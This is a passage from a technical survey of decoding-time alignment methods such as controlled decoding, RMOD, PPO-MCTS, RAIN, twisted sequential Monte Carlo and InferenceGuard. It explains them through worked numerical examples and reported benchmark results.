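| B | always 3 | 3 | 3 |

B has the higher average reward, but A has the higher soft value. A's average of 2 applies if the base model writes the rest of the answer without steering. A decoder that keeps steering after A will choose the ending worth 4 about 98 per cent of the time, because steering gives it $e^4\approx55$ times the weight of the other ending. This raises the average reward after A to about 3.93 and adds a KL divergence of about 0.60. The difference, $3.93-0.60=3.33$, is the soft value, which is the best average reward the decoder can achieve after subtracting the KL penalty for the rest of the answer.

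If the base model is equally likely to start with A or B, and one more token decides the ending after A, the whole calculation is:

| Decoder | Chance of A | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| CD, tokenwise | 27% | 3.25 | 0.27 | 2.98 |
| Exact solution | 58% | 3.54 | 0.36 | 3.18 |

CD achieves most of the possible gain here. It underrates A at the start, but steers correctly whenever it does choose A.

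The disagreement depends on how much the rewards vary and how strong the steering is. When $\beta$ is large, the soft value approaches the average, and in this example both criteria favour B once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.64. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the soft value approaches the highest reward that any continuation can reach. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the rule for computing soft values backwards through a text, which resembles CD-Q's but takes the exponential before averaging over next tokens:

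$$V_\beta(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{V_\beta(x,y_{\le t},z)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

With a pass-or-fail reward, the two criteria always rank prefixes in the same order. If a prefix has probability $P$ of leading to a reward of 1 and otherwise leads to 0, the average inside the logarithm is $1+P(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, which rises with $P$. This may explain why, in *Q♯*, CD did about as well as the theoretically correct method on a task where the model must find a path through a graph. Both methods nearly always succeeded, while REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, did no better than guessing the first step.

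Zhou, Wang and colleagues fix the general problem by training a model to predict the whole distribution of final rewards. For prefix A, the model would learn that 0 and 4 are equally likely, and the decoder can use this distribution to compute the soft value for any $\beta$ without further training. They also collect training data in rounds, in which the steered decoder writes the opening and the base model finishes the answer. This data includes prefixes that the steered decoder often writes but the base model rarely does, on which CD's scorer may be inaccurate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their method was more accurate than CD, with a lower KL divergence.

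### Borrowing an aligned model with Transfer Q*

Another response is to replace the base model's continuations with those of a model that has already gone through alignment training. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, start from the fact that many such models are freely available. At each step, their decoder takes the 10 most probable next tokens from an aligned model, and the aligned model writes a full continuation for each. A reward model rates the results, and the decoder adjusts the token probabilities:

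$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\rho(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat Q(x,y_{\le t})}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the aligned model, $\hat Q$ is the rating of its continuation, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the extra steering. This is close to DeAL's lookahead, except that a better-aligned model generates the trial text.

In the example, a model ideally tuned with $\beta=1$ reaches the ending worth 4 in about 98 per cent of its continuations from A. Transfer Q* therefore estimates A at 3.93 on average and B at 3, and correctly ranks A higher. Its estimate exceeds the soft value because it leaves out the KL divergence penalty. The decoder also applies this estimate to a model that is already more likely to choose A, so with $\alpha=1$ it chooses A about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the exact solution. That isn't necessarily an error by the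 paper's own standard, because Chakraborty and colleagues aim for the highest reward that any decoder could reach and limit drift separately.

They prove a loose upper limit on that drift. For an answer of $T$ tokens with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the KL divergence from the original model is at most $(1/\beta+T/\alpha)\,r_{\max}$. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and 500 tokens, the limit is 501 times the maximum reward.

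If the available model was tuned for a different reward, $r_{\text{BL}}$, the decoder can correct for the mismatch by weighting each continuation in proportion to $\exp((r-r_{\text{BL}})/\beta)$. This gives more weight to continuations that the user's reward model scores higher than the original one did.

GPT-4 compared the methods on 300 prompts in each of three settings. Transfer Q* won or tied against the DPO-tuned model it started from in 70 to 77 per cent of comparisons, and against CD in 65 to 67 per cent. But CD's original code wasn't available, so Chakraborty and colleagues tested an approximation without a trained prefix scorer. The comparison doesn't show whether Transfer Q* beats the learned value function that defines CD. Transfer Q* also returns to generating trial text, which CD was designed to avoid, with 10 continuations for every token.

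Better estimates bring a decoder closer to the exact solution of the KL objective, but that solution keeps some of the base model's bias, which is the problem AAD addresses. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes the rewards instead. In its example, the base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 per cent of the time, and the user values this answer at 1 and a neutral one at 2. With $\beta=1$, the exact solution still gives the left-leaning answer 77 per cent of the time, but changing the rewards to 0 and 3 reduces this to 31 per cent.

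With only two responses, tripling the strength of the steering would have the same effect, but the proposed method differs when there are many. It sets a threshold for each prompt, then gives every response above it the same high reward and every other response zero. Extreme ratings therefore bring no extra reward, so the decoder is not steered toward the few responses that have them, which limits the harm from errors in the reward model.

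### Protecting the worst-served objective

When a user has several objectives, someone has to choose how to weight them, and a fixed choice can sacrifice one objective for another. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, let the decoder set the weights itself at every block. Their method, RMOD, trains one value function per objective with the CD-FUDGE loss and solves

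$$\max_\pi\;\min_w\;\lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)$$

Here $V_g(\pi)$ is the expected value for objective $g$ when $\pi$ chooses the next block, and the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. Minimizing over the weights puts all the weight on the objectives with the lowest expected value, so the decoder can raise the weighted sum only by improving those. At the solution, every objective with a positive weight has the same expected value, and those with zero weight have an expected value at least as high.

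In practice, RMOD samples $K$ blocks from the base model, rates each on every objective, and adjusts the weights over several rounds of a simple calculation. It then keeps the block with the highest weighted total. Suppose it has two candidate blocks:

| Block | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| Y | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Equal weights select X. Harmlessness is the lower score for both blocks, so RMOD moves the weight to harmlessness and selects Y. The weight can move back later in the same answer if helpfulness becomes the lower score. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the model to name the ugliest part of its body. Equal weights led to a harmless but unhelpful reply, while RMOD's reply scored somewhat lower on harmlessness (1.41 versus 1.88) but much higher on helpfulness (1.15 versus −0.35).

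Most of the experiments steered Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google. On HH-RLHF prompts, RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than decoding with fixed weights and several retrained models. Son and colleagues also compared short blocks with best-of-K, using 256-token blocks to stand for complete answers. They report that blockwise methods with $K=4$ already beat best-of-16:

| Block length | $K$ | KL divergence, RMOD (at most) | Worst-case reward, RMOD | Worst-case reward, equal weights |
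|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| 256 | 16 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The finding holds for both ways of setting the weights, so it comes mostly from choosing more often. The limit on KL divergence is also about three times as high. When the limits are nearly equal, at about 3, best-of-16 does better (0.80 against 0.68), which agrees with Mudgal and colleagues' results on helpfulness and harmlessness. Short blocks achieve more reward than long blocks for the same $K$, but less for the same limit on KL divergence.

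RMOD's advantage over equal weights shrinks when the judge isn't one of the reward models used to train RMOD's value functions. Son and colleagues had GPT-4o score harmlessness and helpfulness separately for 1,024 prompts, and counted an answer as a win if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of the base model's answer. RMOD won 59.1 per cent of the time and equal weights 57.6 per cent, a difference of about 15 prompts, which could easily be chance. Best-of-16 with only the helpfulness reward won 58.5 per cent.

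The case for RMOD is stronger when objectives conflict more sharply. On UltraFeedback prompts with five objectives, equal weights improved four of them at the expense of safety, while RMOD raised the safety reward with little loss elsewhere. With up to 10 objectives drawn from a dataset of human values, RMOD still had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights, but both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

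## Revisiting earlier choices with tree search

A decoder that relies on a value function commits to each token or block based on one prediction. If that prediction is wrong, everything that follows builds on the mistake. The decoder can reduce this risk by trying several continuations before it commits, and by running more trials from the openings that have led to good results. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from the Go-playing program AlphaGo, is a method for organising these trials.

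Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, present PPO-MCTS, a decoder that combines MCTS with the two models PPO trains during RLHF: the language model, called the policy, and a value model that predicts how well the policy will do from a given prefix. Developers usually deploy only the policy and often don't save or release the value model.

The value model predicts the final reward minus the KL penalty on the remaining tokens, for continuations generated by the tuned policy. CD's value function is based on continuations from the base model. In the earlier example, prefix A leads to a reward of 0 or 4 and prefix B always leads to 3, so CD values A at 2 and B at 3. With $\beta=1$, an ideal policy and a perfect value model, PPO's value for A would be the soft value, 3.33, which correctly ranks A above B.

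### One search for one token

To choose a token, the decoder builds a small tree of possible continuations over a fixed number of rounds, called simulations. Each node is a prefix. The decoder records how often it has visited each node and keeps an estimate, $Q$, of the return after each possible next token. Every simulation has four stages:

1. Select: starting from the current prefix, the decoder follows the token with the highest selection score, and repeats this until it reaches a prefix it hasn't evaluated.
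2. Expand: the policy computes the next-token probabilities for that prefix, and the decoder attaches the $k$ most probable tokens as new branches.
3. Evaluate: the value model rates the new prefix. There is no trial continuation.
4. Back up: the decoder carries the rating back to the start of the tree. Along the way it adds one to each visit count and recalculates each $Q$ as an average over the branches below, weighted by visits, minus the KL penalty for the token itself.

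The selection score for token $a$ after prefix $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)+c\;p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$

Here $p(a\mid s)$ is the policy's probability for the token, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the prefix, $N(s')$ is the number of visits to the prefix with the token added, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours tokens that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for tokens that are likely under the policy but that the search has rarely tried.

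In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the decoder must continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The policy's most probable next token is "bad", which leads to a negative sentence. The numbers below are invented. The policy gives "bad" a probability of 0.6 and "person" 0.3. The value of the current prefix is 0.5, $c=1$, and the KL penalty is left out.

| Simulation | Score for "bad" | Score for "person" | Selected | Value found |
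|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.60 = 1.10 | 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.80 | "bad" | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 + 0.42 = 0.62 | 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.92 | "person" | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 + 0.52 = 0.72 | 0.8 + 0.26 = 1.06 | "person", then a token after it | 0.9 |

The first simulation follows the policy to "bad" and finds a poor value, so the second tries "person". The search can still return to "bad", because the bonus for "bad" grows with every simulation that doesn't choose it. If the estimate for "person" stays at 0.9, the search returns to "bad" on the eighth simulation.

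After the simulations, the decoder picks the most-visited token or samples one in proportion to the visit counts. It then starts a new search from the longer prefix, reusing the part of the tree below the chosen token. The decoder therefore revisits choices only inside the tree and doesn't change a token after adding it to the answer.

Standard MCTS starts the $Q$ of every new branch at zero. Returns under PPO can be in the tens, so the first branch with a good estimate would beat every untried branch regardless of its exploration bonus, and the search would turn into greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues' PPO-MCTS instead starts each new branch at the value of the prefix it grows from. Without this change, success on the positive-tone writing task fell from 86.7 per cent to 79.7 per cent at best.

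### What the search added to PPO

Liu and colleagues tested tree search on four tasks with GPT-2 large, T5-large and LLaMA-7B, all small models by current standards. Each model had already been tuned for its task with PPO, so the table shows what search adds to that tuning. The best-of-n column uses 50 candidates for tone and 20 for toxicity.

| Measure | PPO policy | Best-of-n | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
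| Positive continuations of negative prompts (%) | 52.4 | 51.5 | 86.7 |
| Negative continuations of positive prompts (%) | 65.3 | 65.6 | 91.1 |
| Highest toxicity in 25 samples (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |
| Accuracy on commonsense questions (%) | 58.7 | not tested | 59.1 |
| Reward for chatbot answers | 1.718 | not tested | 1.753 |

For the commonsense questions, the tuned model writes a relevant fact and a second model uses it to answer. Accuracy without the fact was 55.1 per cent.

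In the table, the value model chose among best-of-n's finished candidates. When the reward model chose instead, best-of-n reached 72.2 per cent on positive continuations, which narrows PPO-MCTS's lead. Human raters more often judged PPO-MCTS's text closer to the desired tone than the policy's ordinary samples (49 per cent to 27 for positive continuations, 47 to 29 for negative). For negative continuations, however, they more often found the ordinary samples more relevant to the prompt (50 per cent to 30), a drawback that did not show up in the automatic measures.

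Further tests on positive continuations separate the contributions of the value model and the search. Replacing the value model with the reward model lowered success to 81.0 per cent. Removing the tree, so that the decoder sampled from 10 candidate tokens by their values alone, lowered it to 62.5 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent for MCTS with 10 candidates and 10 simulations. Part of that gap may arise because the decoder without the tree ignored the policy's probabilities when sampling, whereas CD's tokenwise rule uses them.

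Longer training could match the search, but the text became less fluent. With ten times as many PPO steps, ordinary sampling succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time. Running MCTS on a model trained for five times as many steps raised success to 96.2 per cent, so combining training and search worked better than either alone.

The chatbot task is the closest of the four to what developers usually mean by alignment, and the gain there was small. PPO-MCTS raised the reward by 0.036 points, which under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a 51 per cent chance that people prefer the new answer. In the human evaluation, its win rate was 5 percentage points higher than PPO's. Chatbot answers could run to 256 tokens, compared with 20 for the tone and toxicity tasks, so 20 simulations per token explored a much smaller share of the possible continuations. The training set-up also forced Liu and colleagues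 to leave the KL penalty out of this search.

### Letting the model judge itself with RAIN

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presents Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, a decoder that uses the base model to evaluate whether its own partial answer is harmful. It needs no reward model or value model.

The search tree consists of short blocks of tokens, and the selection rule has the same form as PPO-MCTS's. When the decoder reaches the end of a path, it prompts the model to label the text "harmless", worth +1, or "harmful", worth −1. It does this twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and averages the results because the model may favour whichever option comes first. The decoder then attaches newly sampled blocks and starts again from the root of the tree. A block's value is the average score of all the texts tried that begin with it. After enough rounds, the decoder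 adds the most-visited block to the answer.

Two additions make the search more efficient. The decoder passes part of each score to untried blocks with a similar meaning, so a bad rating for "To rob a bank" also lowers the value of "For robbing". And if all the branches at a point in the tree score poorly and are similar, the decoder samples a new one.

GPT-4 judged the answers to prompts from HH-RLHF. The middle column shows a form of best-of-N in which the model itself picks from 500 of its own answers.

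| Model | Harmless, ordinary decoding (%) | Harmless, best of 500 (%) | Harmless, RAIN (%) | Accuracy of self-evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 52 |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2 | 88.1 | 97.0 | 81 |

All the harmlessness figures are rounded multiples of 1/202, which suggests that the test used 202 prompts. If so, LLaMA 30B gave 30 more harmless answers with RAIN, which is strong evidence of a real gain. For LLaMA 7B the difference is 10 answers, which could be chance, especially since the model's judgements were barely better than random guessing. Larger models also kept their helpfulness, while small ones lost a little.

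Li and colleagues attribute RAIN's advantage over drawing 500 samples to the size of the search space, which random sampling can't cover. This is doubtful for LLaMA 30B, which gives a harmless answer to 82 per cent of prompts on the first attempt, so 500 attempts will usually include one. A more likely reason is that the model sometimes picks a harmful answer from the samples by mistake. RAIN averages many judgements before it commits to a block, which may cancel some of these errors.

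RAIN also weakened an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. On the chat model Vicuna 33B, RAIN cut the attack's success rate from 94 per cent with ordinary decoding to 19 per cent. On Vicuna 7B, the rate fell only from 86 to 72 per cent. The attack targeted ordinary decoding, and Li and colleagues make no claim about attacks designed to defeat RAIN.

### Replacing weak answers with DARWIN

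A decoder can also recover from a bad start by replacing it with a copy of a better one. *Reward Steering with Evolutionary Heuristics for Decoding-time Alignment* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, DARWIN, as heuristic-guided tree search, but DARWIN develops several answers side by side, without keeping visit counts or returning to an earlier prefix.

DARWIN first has the base model rewrite the user's instruction in five ways. "How to make a cake?" might become a request for step-by-step instructions. Each version guides one answer. Every 40 tokens, a reward model rates the partial answers against the original instruction, and the decoder replaces the low-rated ones with copies of the best. Because the ratings use the original instruction, an answer should score badly if its rewrite changed the subject, for example from cats to dogs. The decoder saves the rewrites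 that most often led to top-rated answers, and can rewrite one of them in the next round.

The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Each method generated 15 answers per instruction.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
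|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-15 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 2,023 |
| Replacement, no rewriting | 27.2 | 32.6 | 1,715 |
| Rewriting, no replacement | 32.4 | 26.7 | 2,472 |
| DARWIN | 33.9 | 30.5 | 2,211 |

Rewriting raises the raw win rate but also makes answers longer. Once the benchmark corrects for length, DARWIN leads best-of-15 by only 0.6 points, which is no evidence of a difference on 805 questions. Training with DPO gave a much higher length-controlled win rate of 40.3 per cent. Hung and colleagues claim that DARWIN beats the best retrained version of Mistral-7B by 1.4 points on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but the scores they report are 8.24 and 7.8, a difference of 0.44.

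The quality of the scorer matters more here than it does for best-of-N. With a weaker reward model, one round of DARWIN won 22.7 per cent of the time, less often than best-of-5 with the same reward model (25.5) or the base model without search (25.3). DARWIN uses the reward model repeatedly on unfinished answers, whereas best-of-N uses it once, on finished ones. Replacing answers less often helped. With 80 tokens between replacements instead of 40, one round of DARWIN won 31.0 per cent of the time, which is about the same as best-of-15, though DARWIN used only a third as many answers. CD's results also improved with longer blocks.

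### Resampling with sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) also copies promising partial texts and drops weak ones, but it does so at random, in proportions chosen to produce a specific distribution. At each step the decoder extends every partial text, called a particle, by a token, assigns it a weight, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. A particle with twice the average weight gets two copies on average, and one with a weight near zero probably disappears.

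*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to enforce strict rules. In one example, the model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. A decoder that only blocks forbidden tokens can write "US infl", because "infl" has only four letters, but it then can't finish "inflation". SMC multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability the model gives to the permitted next tokens. If that total is only 0.01 after "infl", the particle loses 99 per cent of its weight, and copies of other particles will probably replace it.

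Rules like this can be checked as the text grows, but a reward model rates finished answers. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) therefore train a twist function, $\psi$, to predict from a prefix how the finished text will score. The target distribution is the base model's distribution with each finished text reweighted by a factor $\phi$. When $\phi=e^{r/\beta}$, this target is the exact solution of the RLHF objective. The ideal twist is the average of $\phi$ over the base model's completions of the prefix, so $\beta\log\psi$ is the soft value.

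When the base model proposes the tokens, a particle's weight at each step is the new twist divided by the previous one:

$$w_t=\frac{\psi_t(y_{\le t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{<t})}$$

At the last step, the true factor $\phi$ replaces the predicted $\psi_t$.

The A-and-B example shows the whole procedure with $\beta=1$. Of 100 particles, about 50 start with A and 50 with B. The ideal twists are $(e^0+e^4)/2\approx27.8$ for A and $e^3\approx20.1$ for B, so resampling leaves about 58 particles with A and 42 with B. The next token then decides the ending:

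| Text | Particles | $\phi$ | Twist | Final weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 0 | 29 | 1 | 27.8 | 0.04 | 1% |
| A, reward 4 | 29 | 54.6 | 27.8 | 1.96 | 57% |
| B, reward 3 | 42 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 1 | 42% |

The last column matches the target distribution. To return one answer, the decoder draws a particle according to these final weights.

An inaccurate twist makes SMC less efficient but doesn't change its target. If the twist were 1 for every prefix, about 50 particles would still start with A, and the final weights would produce the same shares. With only four particles, there would be a 32 per cent chance that none reached the ending worth 4. In MCTS, by contrast, an error in the value model can change the answer. Neither method corrects errors in the reward, since SMC's target depends on it.

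### The best text or a fair sample

PPO-MCTS, RAIN and DARWIN all search for a high-scoring text. In the A-and-B example, a perfect search of this kind would always return A with the ending worth 4, while SMC would return it 57 per cent of the time. Searching for the best text makes sense if the user wants one answer and trusts the scorer.

Maximising the score works less well when the highest-scoring text is an odd one. For example, probability under the base model favours very short texts. Lew and colleagues found that a wide beam search completes "The Fed says" with just "no". More computation makes beam search more likely to find such a text, but brings SMC closer to the target distribution.

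Sampling also preserves variety across runs. PPO-MCTS can add randomness by sampling from its visit counts, but those counts reflect how the search allocated its simulations, and Liu and colleagues don't design them to match the target's probabilities. With SMC, the variety comes from repeated runs. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that resampling makes the final particles of a single run more alike, because many of them come from copies of the same few prefixes.

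The difference matters most for estimating risk. A search for the worst output can show that a model can write something dangerous, but not how often it will. SMC estimates this frequency as a by-product. If $\phi$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for any other, multiplying the average weights from each step gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that the base model writes a harmful text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that developers can use such estimates when deciding whether to release a model.

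Zhao and colleagues tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They looked for stories that a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic, which can take hundreds of thousands of ordinary samples to find. Reweighting complete samples from the base model generally found none. SMC with learned twists eventually produced tight upper and lower bounds on the probability of such a story. Using the twist to choose tokens as well cut the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude. Resampling then made no difference, so most of the benefit in this test came from the learned twist.

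They also measured how closely single samples guided by the twist matched the target. For one-star product reviews written by GPT-2 Medium, the KL divergence from the target was 0.55, against 1.04 for a model retrained with PPO. For toxic stories, PPO did slightly better on this measure (0.98 against 1.11) but worse on the divergence in the other direction (1.32 against 1.07), which penalises a method for missing texts that the target includes. On a third task, filling in missing text, a retraining method designed to avoid such omissions did best.

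### Newer models and newer uses

There seem to be no published tests of MCTS or SMC with an alignment objective on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test, *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. It guides MCTS with the ratio of a small tuned model's probabilities to those of its untuned version, as in weak-to-strong search. The paper reports better results than its baselines on sentiment, summarization and instruction-following tasks, including a rise in average reward from 1.89 to 2.19 on summarization.

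Their search assigns each prefix the highest value found below it instead of the average. An average suits Go, where an opponent chooses half the moves, but a decoder chooses every token and can follow the path to the best ending it has found. If a prefix leads to endings worth 0 and 4 and the search has tried each once, the average is 2 and the maximum is 4. However, a single overestimate can raise the value of a whole branch, whereas averaging would dilute the error.

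Much of the other recent work has different aims. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) analyses SMC for reasoning problems, and *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) extends twisted SMC to diffusion models, which don't generate output token by token from left to right. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that the success of MCTS often depends on how accurately the scorer evaluates intermediate steps, which agrees with DARWIN's results.

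Alignment researchers also use MCTS before deployment, to produce training data. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), another survey, lists many examples. *STAIR* (2025) uses MCTS to generate reasoning about safety, with a reward that avoids the fixed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in DeAL's weighted sum. More helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer but lowers it for an unsafe one, so detailed instructions for something dangerous score worse than vague ones.

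## Treating safety as a limit with InferenceGuard

A decoder that searches for the highest score needs a single number to rank texts by, so a developer who cares about both helpfulness and safety has to combine them. One common way is to subtract a penalty for harm:

$$s(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is a reward for helpfulness, $c$ is a cost that a second trained model assigns for harm, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request and the decoder has two possible answers:

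| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at $\lambda=1$ | Score at $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 5 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A weight of 3 is enough to make the refusal win. But if the instructions were better written and earned a reward of 9, they would score 3 and win again, despite being just as harmful. At any weight, a large enough reward outweighs a given cost. Raising the weight also makes ordinary answers more cautious, as it did in DeAL's weighted mixtures.

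The alternative is a limit, such as a rule that no answer may have a cost above 1. This excludes the instructions regardless of their reward. It also lets the decoder ignore small differences in cost among the permitted answers and pick the most helpful one.

InferenceGuard is a decoder built around such a limit. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, Imperial College London and University College London introduced it in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025). The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but the details and results below come from the February 2025 version.

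### A budget that runs down

Ji and colleagues describe decoding as a constrained Markov decision process. This is the usual search problem, with prefixes as states and tokens as actions, plus a second cost and a limit on its total:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C_{\text{task}}\Big]\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_t\gamma^t C_{\text{safety}}\le d\;\text{ almost surely}$$

The task cost is zero until the answer ends, when it becomes the negative of the reward. The safety cost applies to unfinished answers too, so the decoder can detect safety problems early. The safety budget is $d$, and the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ can make later costs count for less.

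"Almost surely" means with probability one, which is much stricter than a limit on the average. If half of a decoder's answers have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 2, the average meets a limit of 1, but half the answers exceed it.

To enforce the limit during the search, InferenceGuard adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-C_{\text{safety}}}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d$$

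With $\gamma=1$ this is plain subtraction. If the budget is 10 and three successive steps have costs of 3, 4 and 5, the remaining budget is 7, then 3, then −2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first step would leave 7.8 instead of 7, because later costs count for less.

Ji and colleagues then replace the task cost with infinity whenever the remaining budget is zero or less. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a single cost to minimise. The prefix already determines the remaining budget, since the safety cost depends only on the text, but tracking the budget explicitly means a trained model doesn't have to compute it.

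### The critic and the search

InferenceGuard uses a critic, another name for a value function, to predict whether an unfinished answer will stay within the budget. CD's prefix scorer predicts one number, whereas this critic predicts two: the probability that some budget will remain at the end of the answer, and the final task cost.

The critic takes the remaining budget and the base model's internal state as input, rather than text. This state includes the stored results of processing earlier tokens. The base model has already computed it, so the critic can be small and fast. However, this version can't run on a hosted model that returns only text.

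To train the critic, Ji and colleagues had the base model write five answers to each training prompt and scored them. They then trained one of the critic's two outputs to predict from each prefix whether the answer would stay within the budget, and the other to predict its task cost. Training the outputs separately lets a developer change the penalty for exceeding the budget without retraining the critic.

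The search works in blocks, much as blockwise CD does:

1. The base model samples $N$ blocks of tokens.
2. The critic rates the text after each block. If it gives the text a probability above 0.5 of staying within the budget, the text is ranked by predicted task cost. Otherwise it gets a large penalty, $n$.
3. The decoder keeps the best $K$ texts and repeats.
4. Once an answer is complete, the real scores replace the critic's predictions. An answer that has used up its budget gets the penalty $n$.

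Suppose the critic rates three texts as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Probability of staying within budget | Predicted reward | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 9 | penalised |
| B | 0.60 | 4 | first |
| C | 0.95 | 3 | second |

A is rejected despite its high reward, which is the purpose of the limit. But B ranks above C despite a predicted 40 per cent chance of exceeding the budget, because all probabilities above 0.5 of staying within it count equally. If B does exceed the budget, the check on finished answers can reject it, provided the decoder has kept a better alternative.

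Like CD's values, these probabilities apply only if the base model finishes the answer without steering. A decoder that continues from A with steering might still find one of the 30 per cent of endings that stay within the budget.

When the model's developers can query the safety cost at every stage, InferenceGuard can use those costs directly instead of the critic's predictions.

### What the theorem guarantees

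The safety theorem applies to the problem with the infinite penalty. If that problem has an optimal policy with finite expected cost, the policy stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make its expected cost infinite.

The theorem and the results leading up to it rest on several assumptions:

- Safety costs are never negative, so a budget that has run out can't recover.
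- Task costs are bounded and non-negative, and the problem meets some technical continuity conditions.
- The internal state contains everything needed to determine the costs and the next state.
- Some policy can always stay within the budget, which is what the finite expected cost requires.

A second theorem shows that a policy optimal in terms of the internal state is also optimal in terms of the text. It also covers replacing the infinite penalty with a finite penalty $n$ that grows without limit. With no discount, a finite penalty is enough if it is larger than the range of task costs, because every answer over the budget is then worse than any answer within it.

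For text generation, the optimal policy amounts to returning the most helpful of all possible answers that stay within the budget. No decoder can list every possible answer. InferenceGuard samples a limited number of blocks and relies on an approximate critic, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its output stays within the budget.

### Results on two models

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and on the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with 37,400 training examples and 3,400 test examples. They used the reward model from the ARGS experiments and the cost model from Safe RLHF, a method that retrains a language model under a safety constraint. They counted an answer as safe if its total cost was at most 10.

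The table gives the results with the critic and $N=128$:

| Base model | Safe answers | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 91.04% | 6.81 | −1.01 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 100% | 10.27 | −2.94 |

The baselines were best-of-N, beam search, ARGS and RE-Control, which edits the model's internal state during decoding. None was designed for safety, so Ji and colleagues added a weighted cost penalty to each. InferenceGuard had the highest safety rate on both models and also the highest reward on Beaver.

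The penalised baselines often had a reasonable average cost, but they still produced answers over the budget. They were also too cautious with answers that were already safe, which lowered their reward. ARGS produced safe answers with very poor rewards, mostly because the answers were very short. A decoder that always refused would also have a high safety rate, so the rate means little without the reward.

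Ji and colleagues also gave best-of-N and beam search the same budget rule. These versions came closest to InferenceGuard, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the limit itself. The rule didn't help ARGS, which adds one token at a time. The remaining budget doesn't affect ARGS's choices until the budget runs out, and by then ARGS can't change the tokens it has already added.

Beaver's perfect score doesn't establish that answers are safe "almost surely", because even 3,400 answers without a violation couldn't rule out a true violation rate of about one in 1,100. About one in 11 of Alpaca's answers exceeded the budget, which shows more directly that the decoder falls short of the theorem's guarantee. Ji and colleagues' statement that InferenceGuard's maximum total cost stays just under the budget therefore can't be true of all Alpaca's answers.

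### When no candidate passes

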